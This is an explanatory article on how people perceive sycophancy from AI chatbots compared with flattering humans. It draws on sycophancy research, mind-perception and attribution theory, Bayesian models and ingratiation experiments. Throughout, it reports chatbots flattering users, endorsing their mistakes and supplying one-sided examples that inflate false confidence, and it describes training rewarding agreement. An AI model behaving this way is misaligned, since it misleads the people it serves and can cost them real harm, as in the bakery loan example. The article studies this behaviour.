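# Do people judge flattery from an AI differently from flattery by a person?

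## What sycophancy means and why motive is part of it

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or deferring to someone too much. In ordinary usage the word also implies a motive: sycophants say things they do not mean because they hope to gain by it. Since the early 2020s AI researchers have also used the word for a fault in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models often endorse a user's mistake or praise work that does not deserve it. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the replies had become too flattering.

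Suppose the owner of a small bakery plans to borrow against her house and open four branches within a year, although the first shop barely covers its rent. She asks an employee, who expects the plan to fail but wants to be promoted to manage one of the branches. He tells her the plan is brilliant and that she sees chances other people miss. That evening she types the plan into a chatbot, which replies with the same sentence.

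Both replies are wrong, and either could lead her to lose the house. If she knows the employee wants a promotion, she can attribute his praise to that rather than to the plan's merits, and trust it less. The chatbot can't be promoted, which may make its praise seem more honest to her. Or she may ignore the praise as a program's automatic output.

### Definitions with a motive and without one

Dictionary definitions of sycophancy include the motive. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) collected entries from five online dictionaries as a first step towards a questionnaire on how sycophantic a chatbot seems. They marked four themes: obsequiousness (a servile eagerness to please), self-gain, deference to people with power, and insincerity. Self-gain appears in all five entries. In the Merriam-Webster entry the sycophant wants the approval of those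 in power, and in the Cambridge and Collins entries some advantage. Only the Cambridge and Oxford Learner's entries mention insincerity outright, and the Dictionary.com entry ("self-seeking or servile flattery") leaves out the status of the person being flattered.

Sycophancy involved personal gain before it involved praise. The Greek word *sukophantēs*, from "fig" and "to show", arose around the Athenian laws on fig exports and came to mean a person who made false accusations for personal advantage. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) trace this history in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* and conclude that the concept assumes human agency and motivation. The bakery employee fits this concept fully. The chatbot's reply clearly also praises too much, but researchers disagree over whether the word still applies when the motive is missing.

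Most AI researchers leave motive out of their definition of sycophancy. Some early writing on AI safety included it. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra compared sycophantic models to people who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026) and found that recent work has largely dropped assumptions about motive and treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs. They do the same, because researchers cannot directly observe intent in most experiments.

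Some definitions of AI sycophancy still use language that suggests a motive. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) define it as a model's seeking human approval in unwanted ways, but they do not test for a motive. In one test, they asked AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems, and added to some requests that the user liked or disliked the text. The comments became more positive or more negative to match, although the text had not changed. Such a test compares only outputs, so the result is the same whether or not a motive produced them.

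Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy without reference to motive. They score how strongly a reply endorses the belief conveyed by a prompt, from 0 to 1, and define a model's sycophancy as its average score on prompts that convey a false belief. This works for a wrong date or a faulty sum, but not for much of what people bring to chatbots, such as quarrels and life decisions, where there is no factual answer to check against. For those cases, Cheng and colleagues introduced the term social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of a user's self-image, for instance by affirming the user's feelings or taking the user's side in a conflict. Atwell and colleagues compare the model with an ideal reasoner and call the model sycophantic to the extent that it moves further towards the user's position than the evidence warrants.

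These definitions describe different behaviours. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with open agreement with a user's factual or logical errors, and only 12 dealt with praise of the user's abilities, character or work, which is what "sycophancy" mostly means in ordinary use. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers in the field, 94% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. But the researchers differed widely over which behaviours count. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On a scale from −3 to +3, unwarranted praise of the user averaged 1.74, while language that merely conveys deference averaged 0.21.

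The behavioural definitions allow researchers to test a model without settling what goes on inside it, but they leave out the person who receives the reply. Batzner and colleagues found that none of the measures they reviewed covered how people perceive a sycophantic reply, and they proposed that researchers who do not ask people about this should speak of "agreeableness bias" rather than sycophancy. Rehani and colleagues use a questionnaire to ask people about these perceptions.

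### How a model comes to flatter

A chatbot can become agreeable without any wish to please. Developers commonly finish training a chatbot with human feedback. People compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those choices as a score, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 such comparisons and found that a match with the user's beliefs and preferences was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. Truthfulness also counted in a reply's favour, and no single feature changed the odds by more than about 6%. Shapira and colleagues worked out how training affects such a bias. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, so if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting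 ones, even light training raises their share. They then took questions in which the user states a mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The preference for agreement comes from the people who compared the replies, who may have found agreement more supportive or shared the user's mistake.

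In Ye and colleagues' survey, 89% of the experts agreed that training on preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy. That explanation is probably incomplete. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from the base model, which has only learned to continue text, to the finished assistant. They gave each one multiple-choice questions with and without a line such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model shifted towards the suggested answer, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable speaker. But base models largely kept their answers when the user objected, and every version with later training gave way more often. Yao and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues both tested agreement on factual questions, so the evidence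 for the training explanation is stronger for agreement than for praise like the bakery owner received.

### Agency and experience

Whatever caused the chatbot's reply, the owner will judge it by the kind of mind she thinks the speaker has. The standard description of such judgements comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which reports a web survey in which people compared 13 characters two at a time. The characters included an adult man and woman, a baby, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. In each survey, people answered a single question, such as which of two characters is more capable of feeling pain, for all 78 possible pairs. The 2,399 completed surveys covered 18 mental capacities and six personal judgements, such as which character people liked more.

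Gray and colleagues then found two groups of capacities whose ratings rose and fell together from character to character. The first, which they called Experience, contains 11 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, desire and joy. The second, Agency, contains seven: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. A character could be high on one and low on the other. Respondents credited God, for example, with much Agency and little Experience.

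Attributed agency is how much an observer credits something with intentions, plans and control over what it does, whether or not it has them. Attributed experience is how much the observer credits it with feelings, such as caring or wanting to be liked.

A flatterer's motive draws on both Agency and Experience. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, report loadings that show how closely each mental capacity follows each dimension. Planning, defined as making plans and working toward a goal, belongs mainly to Agency (0.82, against 0.55 for Experience). Desire, defined as longing or hoping for things, is more evenly split but leans towards Experience (0.76, against 0.64 for Agency). The employee longs for the promotion and has a plan for getting it. An observer could believe that a chatbot can plan but not that it longs for anything.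 Its praise would then look calculated, but the observer could not name its purpose.

Agency is also related to blame. When asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death, respondents tended to choose the one with more Agency. Deserved punishment had a correlation of 0.82 with Agency and 0.22 with Experience. People who see little agency in a chatbot might therefore blame it less for flattery, although the question was about causing a death, which is very different from flattering someone.

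The survey has limits as evidence about chatbots. Its only machine, Kismet, communicated through gaze, facial expression, posture and babbling, so it could not have praised anyone in words. Respondents were volunteers who found the site through links. The dimensions also rest on average ratings of 13 very different beings, so they describe how people distinguish, for example, a frog from a baby or from God. People may think about the inner workings of one particular speaker in a more complicated way.

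### The open question and four ways to measure it

Rehani and colleagues apply the idea of agency to flattery. Their participants rated only language models, so they could not tell whether their questionnaire would work for human sycophants. They suggest it might not, because if people see language models as less agentic than humans, they may attribute a human's sycophancy to a self-interested aim, such as getting a promotion or being liked, but see no such aim behind a model's. Rehani and colleagues do not claim that this happens, and they say that even if it does, its effect on how sycophantic the speaker seems is unclear.

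Two lines of evidence suggest different answers. Folk and colleagues (2025) found that people differ in how much they anthropomorphise language models, meaning how readily they attribute human characteristics such as feelings or intentions to them, and that this predicts how socially connected they feel to the models. Someone who anthropomorphises readily may see little difference between the employee and the chatbot. However, Rubin and colleagues (2025) found that people perceived the same AI-written empathetic reply differently, and felt differently, depending on whether it was labelled as written by a human or an AI. Those replies offered empathy rather than flattery, and the label could have affected people for reasons other than perceived motive.

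Whether people judge the two flatterers differently can mean four things, and studies seldom measure all of them. In the bakery case:

- Does the owner notice that the reply is excessive? Her rating of how sycophantic the speaker is, or perceived sycophancy, may differ from how sycophantic the speaker really was.
- What motive does she see in it, if any?
- What does she think of the speaker: is he, or it, likeable, trustworthy, worth asking again?
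- Does the praise change what she believes or intends to do? This is influence, and here it means whether she takes out the loan.

A person can notice flattery without suspecting a motive, suspect a motive without thinking less of the flatterer, or think less of the flatterer and still take the advice. The owner might call the chatbot's reply sycophantic but see no self-interest in it, because she thinks of the chatbot as a product that its makers built to be agreeable. She would then be using the word much as AI researchers do. If an experiment found that a source label changed the motive people saw but not how sycophantic they found the reply, that would be evidence that many people use the word this way. An experiment that measured only perceived sycophancy could not show this, because people might rate the human and the machine as equally sycophantic while having very different ideas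 about why each one flattered them.

People can think well of a flatterer even when the motive is visible. Rehani and colleagues cite work by Chan and Sengupta (2010) in which clearly insincere flattery still produced favourable impressions. Liking a flatterer is also different from being influenced by one. Rathje and colleagues (2025) separated a chatbot's validating language from its one-sided choice of facts. According to Ye and colleagues' summary, validation mainly raised people's enjoyment and their opinion of the chatbot, while the one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. A study that asked only how much people liked the chatbot would have missed most of this effect on attitudes.

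Sycophancy can also influence people without their noticing it. Participants in Rehani and colleagues' studies read a conversation between a chatbot and somebody else. Rehani and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be less visible to its target, because people who think their own view makes sense will take agreement with it as appropriate. A stranger who reads the bakery owner's exchange may find the chatbot's praise absurd, but that would be poor evidence of how the owner, who believes in her four branches, took it.

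## How motive and agency could enter the judgement

The bakery owner could come to think less of a flatterer in four steps. First, she believes the speaker has agency, meaning intentions and plans. Second, she infers what the speaker hopes to gain. Third, she discounts the praise, because that hope would explain it whether or not her own plan is good. Fourth, she lowers her opinion of the speaker for trying to manipulate her. If she believes the chatbot has no intentions, the later steps don't follow.

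### From a visible motive to a lower opinion

Attribution theory, the part of social psychology that studies how people explain events and behaviour, accounts for the discounting. Kelley's (1973) review of his work on the subject, *The processes of causal attribution*, includes the discounting principle, which says that people give one cause less credit for an effect when they can see another plausible cause. Khemlani and Oppenheimer (2010), in *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another*, give an example. You find the lawn wet in the morning and assume that your new automatic sprinkler worked. Then you read that it rained overnight, and you become less sure. The sprinkler may still have worked, but the rain is enough to explain the wet grass. In the bakery, the employee's honest opinion is like the sprinkler, and his wish for promotion is like the rain.

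Khemlani and Oppenheimer distinguish two results of such reasoning. Suppose the owner gives her plan an even chance of success, becomes more confident after hearing the praise, and then learns about the promotion. If her confidence drops back to an even chance, she has explained the praise away. If it drops further, she has discounted in a stricter sense, because she now treats the praise as evidence against the plan. Returning to an even chance is easy to justify, but dropping below it takes an extra reason, for example that this employee flatters most when a plan is weak.

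How much she should discount the praise depends on four factors, which Morris and Larrick set out in 1995. The first is how likely honest approval was before she heard the praise. The second is how reliably the wish for promotion produces praise, since an ambitious employee may still keep quiet. The third is how many other reasons there could be for the praise. The fourth is whether the motive and the approval are independent. They may not be, because an employee who believes in the plan has more reason to want to run one of its branches, so his ambition could count slightly in the plan's favour.

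People do not always discount. In a 1998 review, McClure noted that many experiments had used a single scale with the person at one end and the situation at the other, so participants could not give more weight to one without giving less to the other. Many of the effects disappeared when researchers dropped that scale. Khemlani and Oppenheimer still regard discounting as widespread. In one of their examples, an author protects his self-esteem by blaming a bad review on the reviewer's rival theory. Discounting flattery would instead hurt the flattered person's self-esteem, so people may be slower to do it. Experiments on human flatterers provide evidence on whether people discount flattery.

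Praise is also harder to interpret than criticism. Jones and Davis argued in 1965 that people infer more about a person from undesirable behaviour, because fewer alternative explanations come to mind. A compliment could come from ambition, kindness or politeness. But if the employee told the owner that her plan would fail, he would risk his promotion, so she could hardly explain the remark unless he believed it. A chatbot risks nothing by disagreeing, so she cannot draw the same inference from its criticism.

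Kelley's principle applies once the owner suspects a motive, but it does not explain how she comes to suspect one. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, addressed that question for advertising and selling. They proposed that people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics, and how to cope with them. Consumers then use a sales attempt to refine their attitudes towards both the product and the marketer. In the bakery, the plan corresponds to the product and the flatterer to the marketer, so the model separates the flattery's influence on the owner's view of her plan from her opinion of the flatterer.

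Isaac and Calder (2025) write in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* that persuasion knowledge includes familiarity with common tactics and assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve by using them. The owner may recognise "you see chances other people miss" as a stock compliment but have no idea what a chatbot would hope to achieve by it.

Recognising a tactic does not always make people think less of whoever uses it. Most research on persuasion knowledge has linked it to scepticism, but *Beyond Skepticism*, an article in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reports four studies in which using this knowledge could make a persuader more credible. For instance, a shopper who knows how sellers operate might trust a seller more for offering a refund.

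### Four predictions for an AI flatterer

The owner may reason that a machine has nothing to gain, so its praise must reflect the plan's merits. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar describes a rule of thumb, the machine heuristic, by which people assume that machines are more objective and accurate than humans. This gives her a positive reason to trust the reply, beyond the chatbot's lack of a motive to flatter. If she applies the heuristic, she should see the chatbot as less sycophantic than the employee, think better of it and be more influenced by it. The heuristic seems better suited to sums than to business plans, though, since people may doubt that a machine can judge a plan at all.

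Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon's work on "computers as social actors" suggests that an owner flattered by a chatbot will respond as she would to flattery from an employee. In their account, people apply social rules such as politeness to computers while knowing, and saying, that a computer is not a person. Cues such as language trigger these habits without the user considering whether they fit, so the response does not depend on believing that the machine has a mind. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adds a reason to expect this with flattery: people want to think well of themselves and readily accept praise that helps them do so, whether it comes from a person or a program. The owner might therefore like the chatbot as much as she would like the employee, yet deny when asked that it had any motive.

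People might also value praise from a chatbot less because nobody means it. This prediction depends on whether they attribute experience, the capacity to feel, to the chatbot. Part of the pleasure of a compliment is being admired, and an owner who thinks a chatbot feels nothing will miss that, however accurate the praise is. This is not discounting in Kelley's sense, because she has not found a rival cause for the praise. She could enjoy the praise less and still treat it as evidence, just as builders trust a spirit level although it means nothing by its reading. The praise would influence her less only if praise works by making people feel valued, or if she assumes that a chatbot that doesn't mean its praise also doesn't know whether it is accurate.

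Finally, she may suspect the company behind the chatbot instead. A company can gain from repeat customers, and *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) notes that users engage more with agreeable chatbots. If she knows this, she can go through the same four steps with the company as the agent. The company has plans and wants to keep her as a customer, so she discounts what its chatbot tells her. Her opinion of the company would fall, but she might not blame the chatbot.

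The table sets out what each view predicts for a chatbot, compared with a self-interested person who uses the same words.

| View of the chatbot | Perceived sycophancy | Motive seen | Opinion of the speaker | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has nothing to gain | Lower | None | Better | Stronger |
| People treat it like a person | The same | The same, though people may deny it when asked | The same | The same |
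| Nobody means the praise | The same | None | Worse: the praise seems hollow | Weaker, if praise works by making people feel valued |
| The company has a motive | The same, if people recognise the tactic | The company's wish to keep its customers | Worse for the company, perhaps not for the chatbot | As weak as from a person, if the company's motive is as obvious |

Some people may think a chatbot has nothing to gain from flattery, while others may think nobody means the praise. Both groups would say there is no motive, so a question about motive cannot tell them apart, even though their opinions of the chatbot should differ. A question about the chatbot's own motives could also miss any motive respondents see in the company, because they might truthfully answer that the chatbot wants nothing.

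The same person can fit more than one row. Du and colleagues propose that people process an AI's flattery along two routes and can switch between them. The quick route relies on rules of thumb, while on the slower one people check whether the praise is accurate. The machine heuristic and the social habit both fit the quick route. Suspicion of the company probably takes more thought, so the owner might like the chatbot at first and question the company's motives the next day.

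### Different causes and different perceptions

Human and AI sycophancy have different causes. Du and colleagues find that research on human flatterers repeatedly describes them as slavish and as speaking to get something. They attribute AI sycophancy to training and design. Batzner and colleagues draw a similar contrast from the history of the word and show that AI researchers have been uneasy with the term. One team replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between the August and October 2024 versions of the same paper. Another group treats the behaviour as specification gaming, in which a system learns something its developers did not intend because training rewarded it.

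The contrast is not always sharp, since some people flatter from habit, with no aim, and a company could decide to keep a model agreeable because customers like it. Even if the causes differed sharply, we could infer a difference in how people perceive the two flatterers only if people know or guess the cause and judge by it. The owner sees neither the employee's ambition nor the chatbot's training, so she judges by her beliefs about the cause, which may be wrong in both cases. If the employee hides his hopes well, she will take him for an honest admirer. If she imagines that the chatbot wants to be liked, she will attribute a motive to it that training did not put there.

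Du and colleagues say that people may respond to AI flattery as they do to human flattery, and cite studies in which flattery from a computer pleased users who knew it was insincere. Only one of the papers Batzner and colleagues reviewed used human raters, and those raters judged the model's overall performance.

Some of the differences that Du and colleagues list are visible, however, and could affect perception without any thought about motives:

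- **Hierarchy.** The employee flatters someone who has power over his career, and both of them know it. A chatbot has no fixed rank and can be an assistant, an expert or a confidant in the same conversation.
- **Initiative.** A skilled human flatterer creates openings for praise. A chatbot mostly waits for the user to state a view and then agrees.
- **Nonverbal signals.** The employee can smile, nod and hold her gaze, while most AI flattery is text.
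- **Audience.** Colleagues may witness the employee's flattery and ridicule it. Usually nobody else sees the chatbot's.
- **Consistency.** A chatbot may begin with a counter-argument and drop it when the user pushes back.

An unprompted compliment looks more like a tactic than praise given in answer to a question, so people may suspect a chatbot less because it usually speaks only when asked. A colleague's reaction could alert a business owner to an employee's flattery, but she gets no such warning in a private chat with a chatbot. She might still notice the flattery if the chatbot suddenly reversed its opinion. People might therefore judge the two flatterers differently in daily life even if the source made no difference by itself. Experiments that change only the source label on the same words measure the effect of believing that they came from a person or an AI, but remove most of these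 other differences.

### What praise is worth as evidence

How much the owner should discount praise is a question for probability theory. Suppose she gives her plan a 0.5 chance of being good. An honest friend praises good plans with probability 0.9 and bad ones with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule, which sets out how to revise a belief in the light of new evidence, gives her belief after the friend's praise:

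P(good | praise) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.82

The next table repeats the calculation for a self-interested flatterer and for a model that affirms nearly everything. The probabilities are illustrative. The last column gives her belief if the speaker withholds praise.

| Speaker | Praises a good plan | Praises a bad plan | Belief after praise | Belief after no praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
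| Honest friend | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Self-interested flatterer | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Model that affirms nearly everything | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

An owner who assumes the model is honest because it has no motive to flatter her will apply the friend's probabilities to it. She then arrives at 0.82 when she should be at 0.51, and may borrow against her house based on that estimate. Her error would be slightly smaller if she mistook the employee for an honest friend, and the promotion would give her a reason to doubt his praise.

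Motive does not appear in the formula. With an even prior, the owner's belief after hearing praise should depend only on how many times more likely the speaker is to praise a good plan than a bad one. That ratio is 4.5 for the friend, about 1.2 for the flatterer and just under 1.1 for the model. Someone with a strong interest can also have a high ratio. For example, an entirely self-interested investor who will put her own money into the four branches might praise good plans with probability 0.9 and bad ones with probability 0.1. Her praise should raise the owner's belief that the plan is good to 0.90.

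Motive is therefore only a clue to how well praise tracks merit. It often works with people, because those who gain by pleasing you tend to praise you whether or not you deserve it. It fails with a model whose training has made it agree with almost everyone. Ignoring praise because nobody means it is no safer as a rule. That happens to give nearly the right answer for this model, but it would discard useful advice from a model that could tell good plans from bad.

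*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) defines AI sycophancy in a way that fits this calculation. It divides a model's answers into honest ones, which report the model's own signal about the question, and sycophantic ones, which repeat the user's stated view regardless of that signal. The sycophancy rate, λ, is the probability of a sycophantic answer. If λ is 0.5 and the honest answers are as good as the friend's, the probability that the model endorses a plan the user favours is 0.95 for a good plan and 0.6 for a bad one. Its praise should raise the owner's belief to 0.61. If λ is 1, the praise carries no information.

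She will not usually know the rate, but she can learn about it from the praise. Suppose she thinks a new chatbot is equally likely to judge as well as her friend or to praise nearly everything. One compliment should raise her belief that the plan is good to 0.63 and lower her belief that the chatbot judges well from 0.5 to 0.37, because an indiscriminate flatterer was more likely to give it. If the chatbot praises three different plans, each with an even chance of being good, her belief that it judges well should fall to 0.17, and her belief that each plan is good should be only 0.57. She can do this without considering the chatbot's motives. If she has decided that a machine with no motive must be honest, she will not learn from the pattern of its praise.

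### When the chatbot also supplies the evidence

The reasons and examples that chatbots give along with praise can mislead even a careful reasoner. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a user who tells a chatbot her hypothesis, *h\**, and receives an example, *d*. An unbiased chatbot would ignore *h\** and draw the example from the true process, but a sycophantic one draws it from *p(d | h\*)*, the distribution of examples that would occur if *h\** were true. The user does not know this, so she updates her beliefs as if the example came from the true process. She makes the same mistake as the owner who applies her friend's probabilities to the chatbot.

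Batista and Griffiths show that, on average, an exchange of this kind does not change belief in any hypothesis. Each user receives examples that support her own guess, and the gains and losses in belief cancel across users. But a user who keeps asking about the same hypothesis keeps receiving examples that fit it, and she grows more confident without getting closer to the truth. If she knew how the chatbot chose its examples, they would not change her confidence, because she would have received the same ones whether or not she was right.

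They tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them with the help of a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them a new sequence.

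Some participants used a chatbot instructed to choose sequences that fitted their guess. If the guess was "increases by 2", it might offer 8-10-12, which also obeys the true rule. In this group, 8.4% found the rule, and confidence rose by 9.5 points. Results were similar with the ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions about which sequences to choose. In that group, 5.9% found the rule and confidence rose by 5.4 points. When the sequences came from a list of random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points. The comparison of confidence with the random group is less certain because more people in that group left before giving a final rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed).

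A fourth group used a chatbot that was told to praise their thinking and make them feel intelligent, but was given no instructions about sequences. In this group 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. So the damage seems to come mainly from the choice of examples, and praise did not clearly add to it. However, the puzzle was abstract and had low stakes. Batista and Griffiths did not ask participants what they thought of the chatbot or its motives, so the results cannot show whether people trusted it because it had nothing to gain.

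Chandra and colleagues simulated what happens when the user does suspect sycophancy. Their user is unsure which of two claims is true and states an opinion in each of 100 exchanges. With some probability the chatbot replies with whatever best supports that opinion, true or not, and otherwise reports a randomly chosen relevant fact. When every reply was sycophantic, a user who assumed the chatbot was impartial became at least 99% sure of the false claim in half of the simulated conversations.

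They then made the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic and let her estimate how often, as the owner could with her three plans. This user reasons only about the rate of sycophancy, and the chatbot in the model is not trying to convince her of anything. She went badly wrong far less often than before, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher rates the risk fell again because she soon noticed the constant agreement. A chatbot restricted to true statements misled her more often than one that could invent facts, probably because a one-sided choice of true statements is harder to detect.

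## Experiments on human flatterers

Social psychologists study flattery as a form of ingratiation, which means making yourself likeable to someone for your own benefit. In Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, for example, helping a friend study for an exam counts as ingratiation if you hope to borrow the friend's car later, but not if you only want to be useful.

Edward Jones, whose 1964 book is also called *Ingratiation*, noted that ingratiators usually want something definite, such as a date, a loan, a raise or a good grade. These things generally come from people with more power or status, so the typical flatterer is talking to a superior. Vonk writes that observers recognise this kind of flattery very easily, because the flatterer's dependence alerts them to a possible ulterior motive. Flattery is therefore most suspect when the flatterer most needs it to work, which Larsen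 calls the ingratiator's dilemma in *Flattery Will Get You*. The bakery employee who wants to manage a branch has this problem, but a colleague about to retire could praise the plan in the same words and sound honest.

Flatterers can escape the dilemma by meaning what they say. James Westphal and Guy Shani studied people who hoped for a seat on another company's board, in the six months before the nominations. According to the British Psychological Society (BPS), the researchers suspected that successful ingratiators come to like the person they flatter, because a fake smile or a hesitant compliment would give them away if they were pretending. A chatbot doesn't obviously need anything from the user, so it seems not to face the dilemma.

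### How well flattery works on average

*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) combined the results of earlier experiments and workplace studies. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance, and a significantly larger one on how much they liked the ingratiator.

The forum post *Political Skills which Increase Income* summarises Gordon's tables, which cover 69 studies. Flattery had an average effect of 0.31, agreeing with the other person's opinions 0.23, and doing favours 0.05. These figures are Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 means that about 62% of people who receive flattery rate the speaker above the average given by people who don't, compared with 50% if flattery had no effect.

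Gordon found that the size of the effect depended on how transparent the ingratiation was, whether the person judging it was the target or an observer, and whether it was aimed at a superior, a subordinate or a peer. According to the post, flattery still works when the target realises what is happening, but less well. Flattery was the most effective tactic in all three directions, and its lead over the other tactics was largest when people addressed their superiors. This is surprising if people are more suspicious of flattery from someone who depends on them, unless superiors are slower than everyone else to suspect it.

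According to the post, ingratiation worked much better in the laboratory than in real workplaces, where its average effect was negative. When Gordon took transparency into account, the setting no longer made a significant difference. Close colleagues may be better than strangers at noticing that someone has changed his behaviour to please. But Higgins, Judge and Ferris, who reviewed studies of influence at work in 2003, found positive correlations between ingratiation and success in both settings, 0.33 in the laboratory and 0.21 in workplaces. If familiarity does make flattery more transparent, a short experiment with a stranger, or with a chatbot participants have never used, will overstate how well flattery works on someone who has dealt with the flatterer for months.

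### What makes people suspicious

*The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998) provides the clearest evidence that motive changes how people interpret friendly behaviour. In the first two experiments, participants judged someone who was likeable towards superiors and dislikeable towards subordinates to be extremely dislikeable and "slimy". Friendliness to a boss could come from a friendly nature, but unkindness to subordinates makes that much less plausible and makes ambition the obvious explanation. Vonk also reports that likeable behaviour towards superiors makes people suspect an ulterior motive.

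That suspicion has a milder effect when people judge the friendly act on its own. In *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates* (Vonk, 1999), 129 people rated how favourable 20 behaviours were when directed at either a superior or a subordinate. They gave likeable behaviours more moderate ratings when the recipient was a superior. People would therefore think somewhat better of the employee for his praise, but less so than if he had said the same words to an apprentice.

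People catch a human flatterer partly by seeing him treat others differently. They don't see that contrast in a chatbot that praises everyone. A business owner whose plan it praised could still discover the flattery by learning that it had praised a rival's plan just as warmly. She would then doubt its judgement but have no reason to call it slimy.

People who know that flatterers have motives do not always think of it in time. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, studied this in customers' dealings with salespeople. They proposed that customers use what they know about persuasion only once they infer that the salesperson may have a motive to persuade, and that this inference depends on how readily such a motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity the customer has to spare. According to the textbook chapter *Persuasion and attitude change*, they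 found that both factors affect the inference. A customer who knows that salespeople flatter to sell may therefore take a compliment as sincere because she is busy comparing two coats.

Mental load could also help explain why targets are less suspicious than observers. The target has to listen, answer and decide what to buy, while an observer can give full attention to the salesperson.

In *Impressions of impression management*, Ham and Vonk (2011) argue that suspicion doesn't always take effort, and that people infer ulterior motives as spontaneously as they infer other traits. Participants read sentences such as "John volunteered to help paint his boss' house", which could suggest either that John is helpful or that he is ingratiating. Ham and Vonk report evidence of spontaneous suspicion from a relearning test, which relies on people learning a word more easily if they have already thought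 of it.

The two accounts are compatible if people become suspicious quickly when a cue is obvious and slowly when it isn't. The word "boss" reveals John's motive, but a conversation with a chatbot contains no such cue to the interests of the company behind it. Someone using the chatbot to work through a difficult business plan may also have little attention left to consider those interests.

### Why observers are harsher than targets

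*Evaluation of an ingratiator by target persons and bystanders* (Jones, Stires and colleagues, 1968) was an early comparison of how targets and bystanders judge an ingratiator. According to Vonk's encyclopedia entry, observers tend to notice ingratiation quickly, while targets are less suspicious. Targets also tend to like the ingratiator and become more willing to do favours. The ingratiator may not notice his own insincerity either. Jones saw this as an unspoken conspiracy, in which the ingratiator gets closer to what he wants, the target enjoys the praise, and neither has much reason to look at the exchange critically.

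Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, cite Vonk's 2002 paper *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* for the view that people judge their own flatterers favourably because they want to believe the good things they hear about themselves. Observers don't have that reason to believe the praise, and they are more likely to see a cynical motive. Rogers and colleagues add other reasons from earlier research. Most people already think well of themselves, so praise seems accurate and they don't look for another explanation. They also find it hard to dislike someone who admires them, and may feel that they owe the flatterer something.

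Vanity and mental load lead to different predictions about chatbots. If people are lenient toward flatterers because they are mentally busy, a user with time to reread a chatbot's reply should become more suspicious. If they are lenient because they want the praise to be true, rereading may not make them more suspicious, and they have as much reason to excuse a machine as a person.

Rogers and colleagues also studied how observers judge a leader who rewards a flatterer with a favour. They ran seven studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in all. Observers often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery. They thought such leaders less competent, felt less committed to them and considered their organisations less fair. Their views of the leader's warmth were mixed, since granting a favour could make an unfamiliar leader seem warmer.

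Rogers and colleagues suggest that this happens because people expect others to share their attitudes. The flattery seems obvious to observers, so they assume that a shrewd leader would see through it too, and they take the favour as a sign that this leader didn't. They may be wrong, because a leader can recognise flattery and grant the favour anyway. If the bakery owner promoted the employee the week after he praised her plan, the other staff would probably conclude that she hadn't seen through his flattery.

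Some of that harshness comes from observers' resentment that the leader favours the flatterer over people who have not flattered. A chatbot that praises the owner of the bakery does not take a promotion from anyone who works there, so a person who reads her conversation with it has less reason to be resentful.

Observers can react badly to flattery even when they see no ulterior motive. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied people who see someone else receive a compliment that appears sincere. In an example from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2016), a salesperson praises another customer's fashion sense after the purchase, when there is no longer a sale to win. Observers may judge such praise favourably on reflection, but they also spontaneously compare themselves with the person who received it, which produces a negative reaction. NTU's *Flattery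 will get you everything* describes the same pattern and attributes the reaction to envy, which made observers unconsciously dislike both the salesperson and the other customer.

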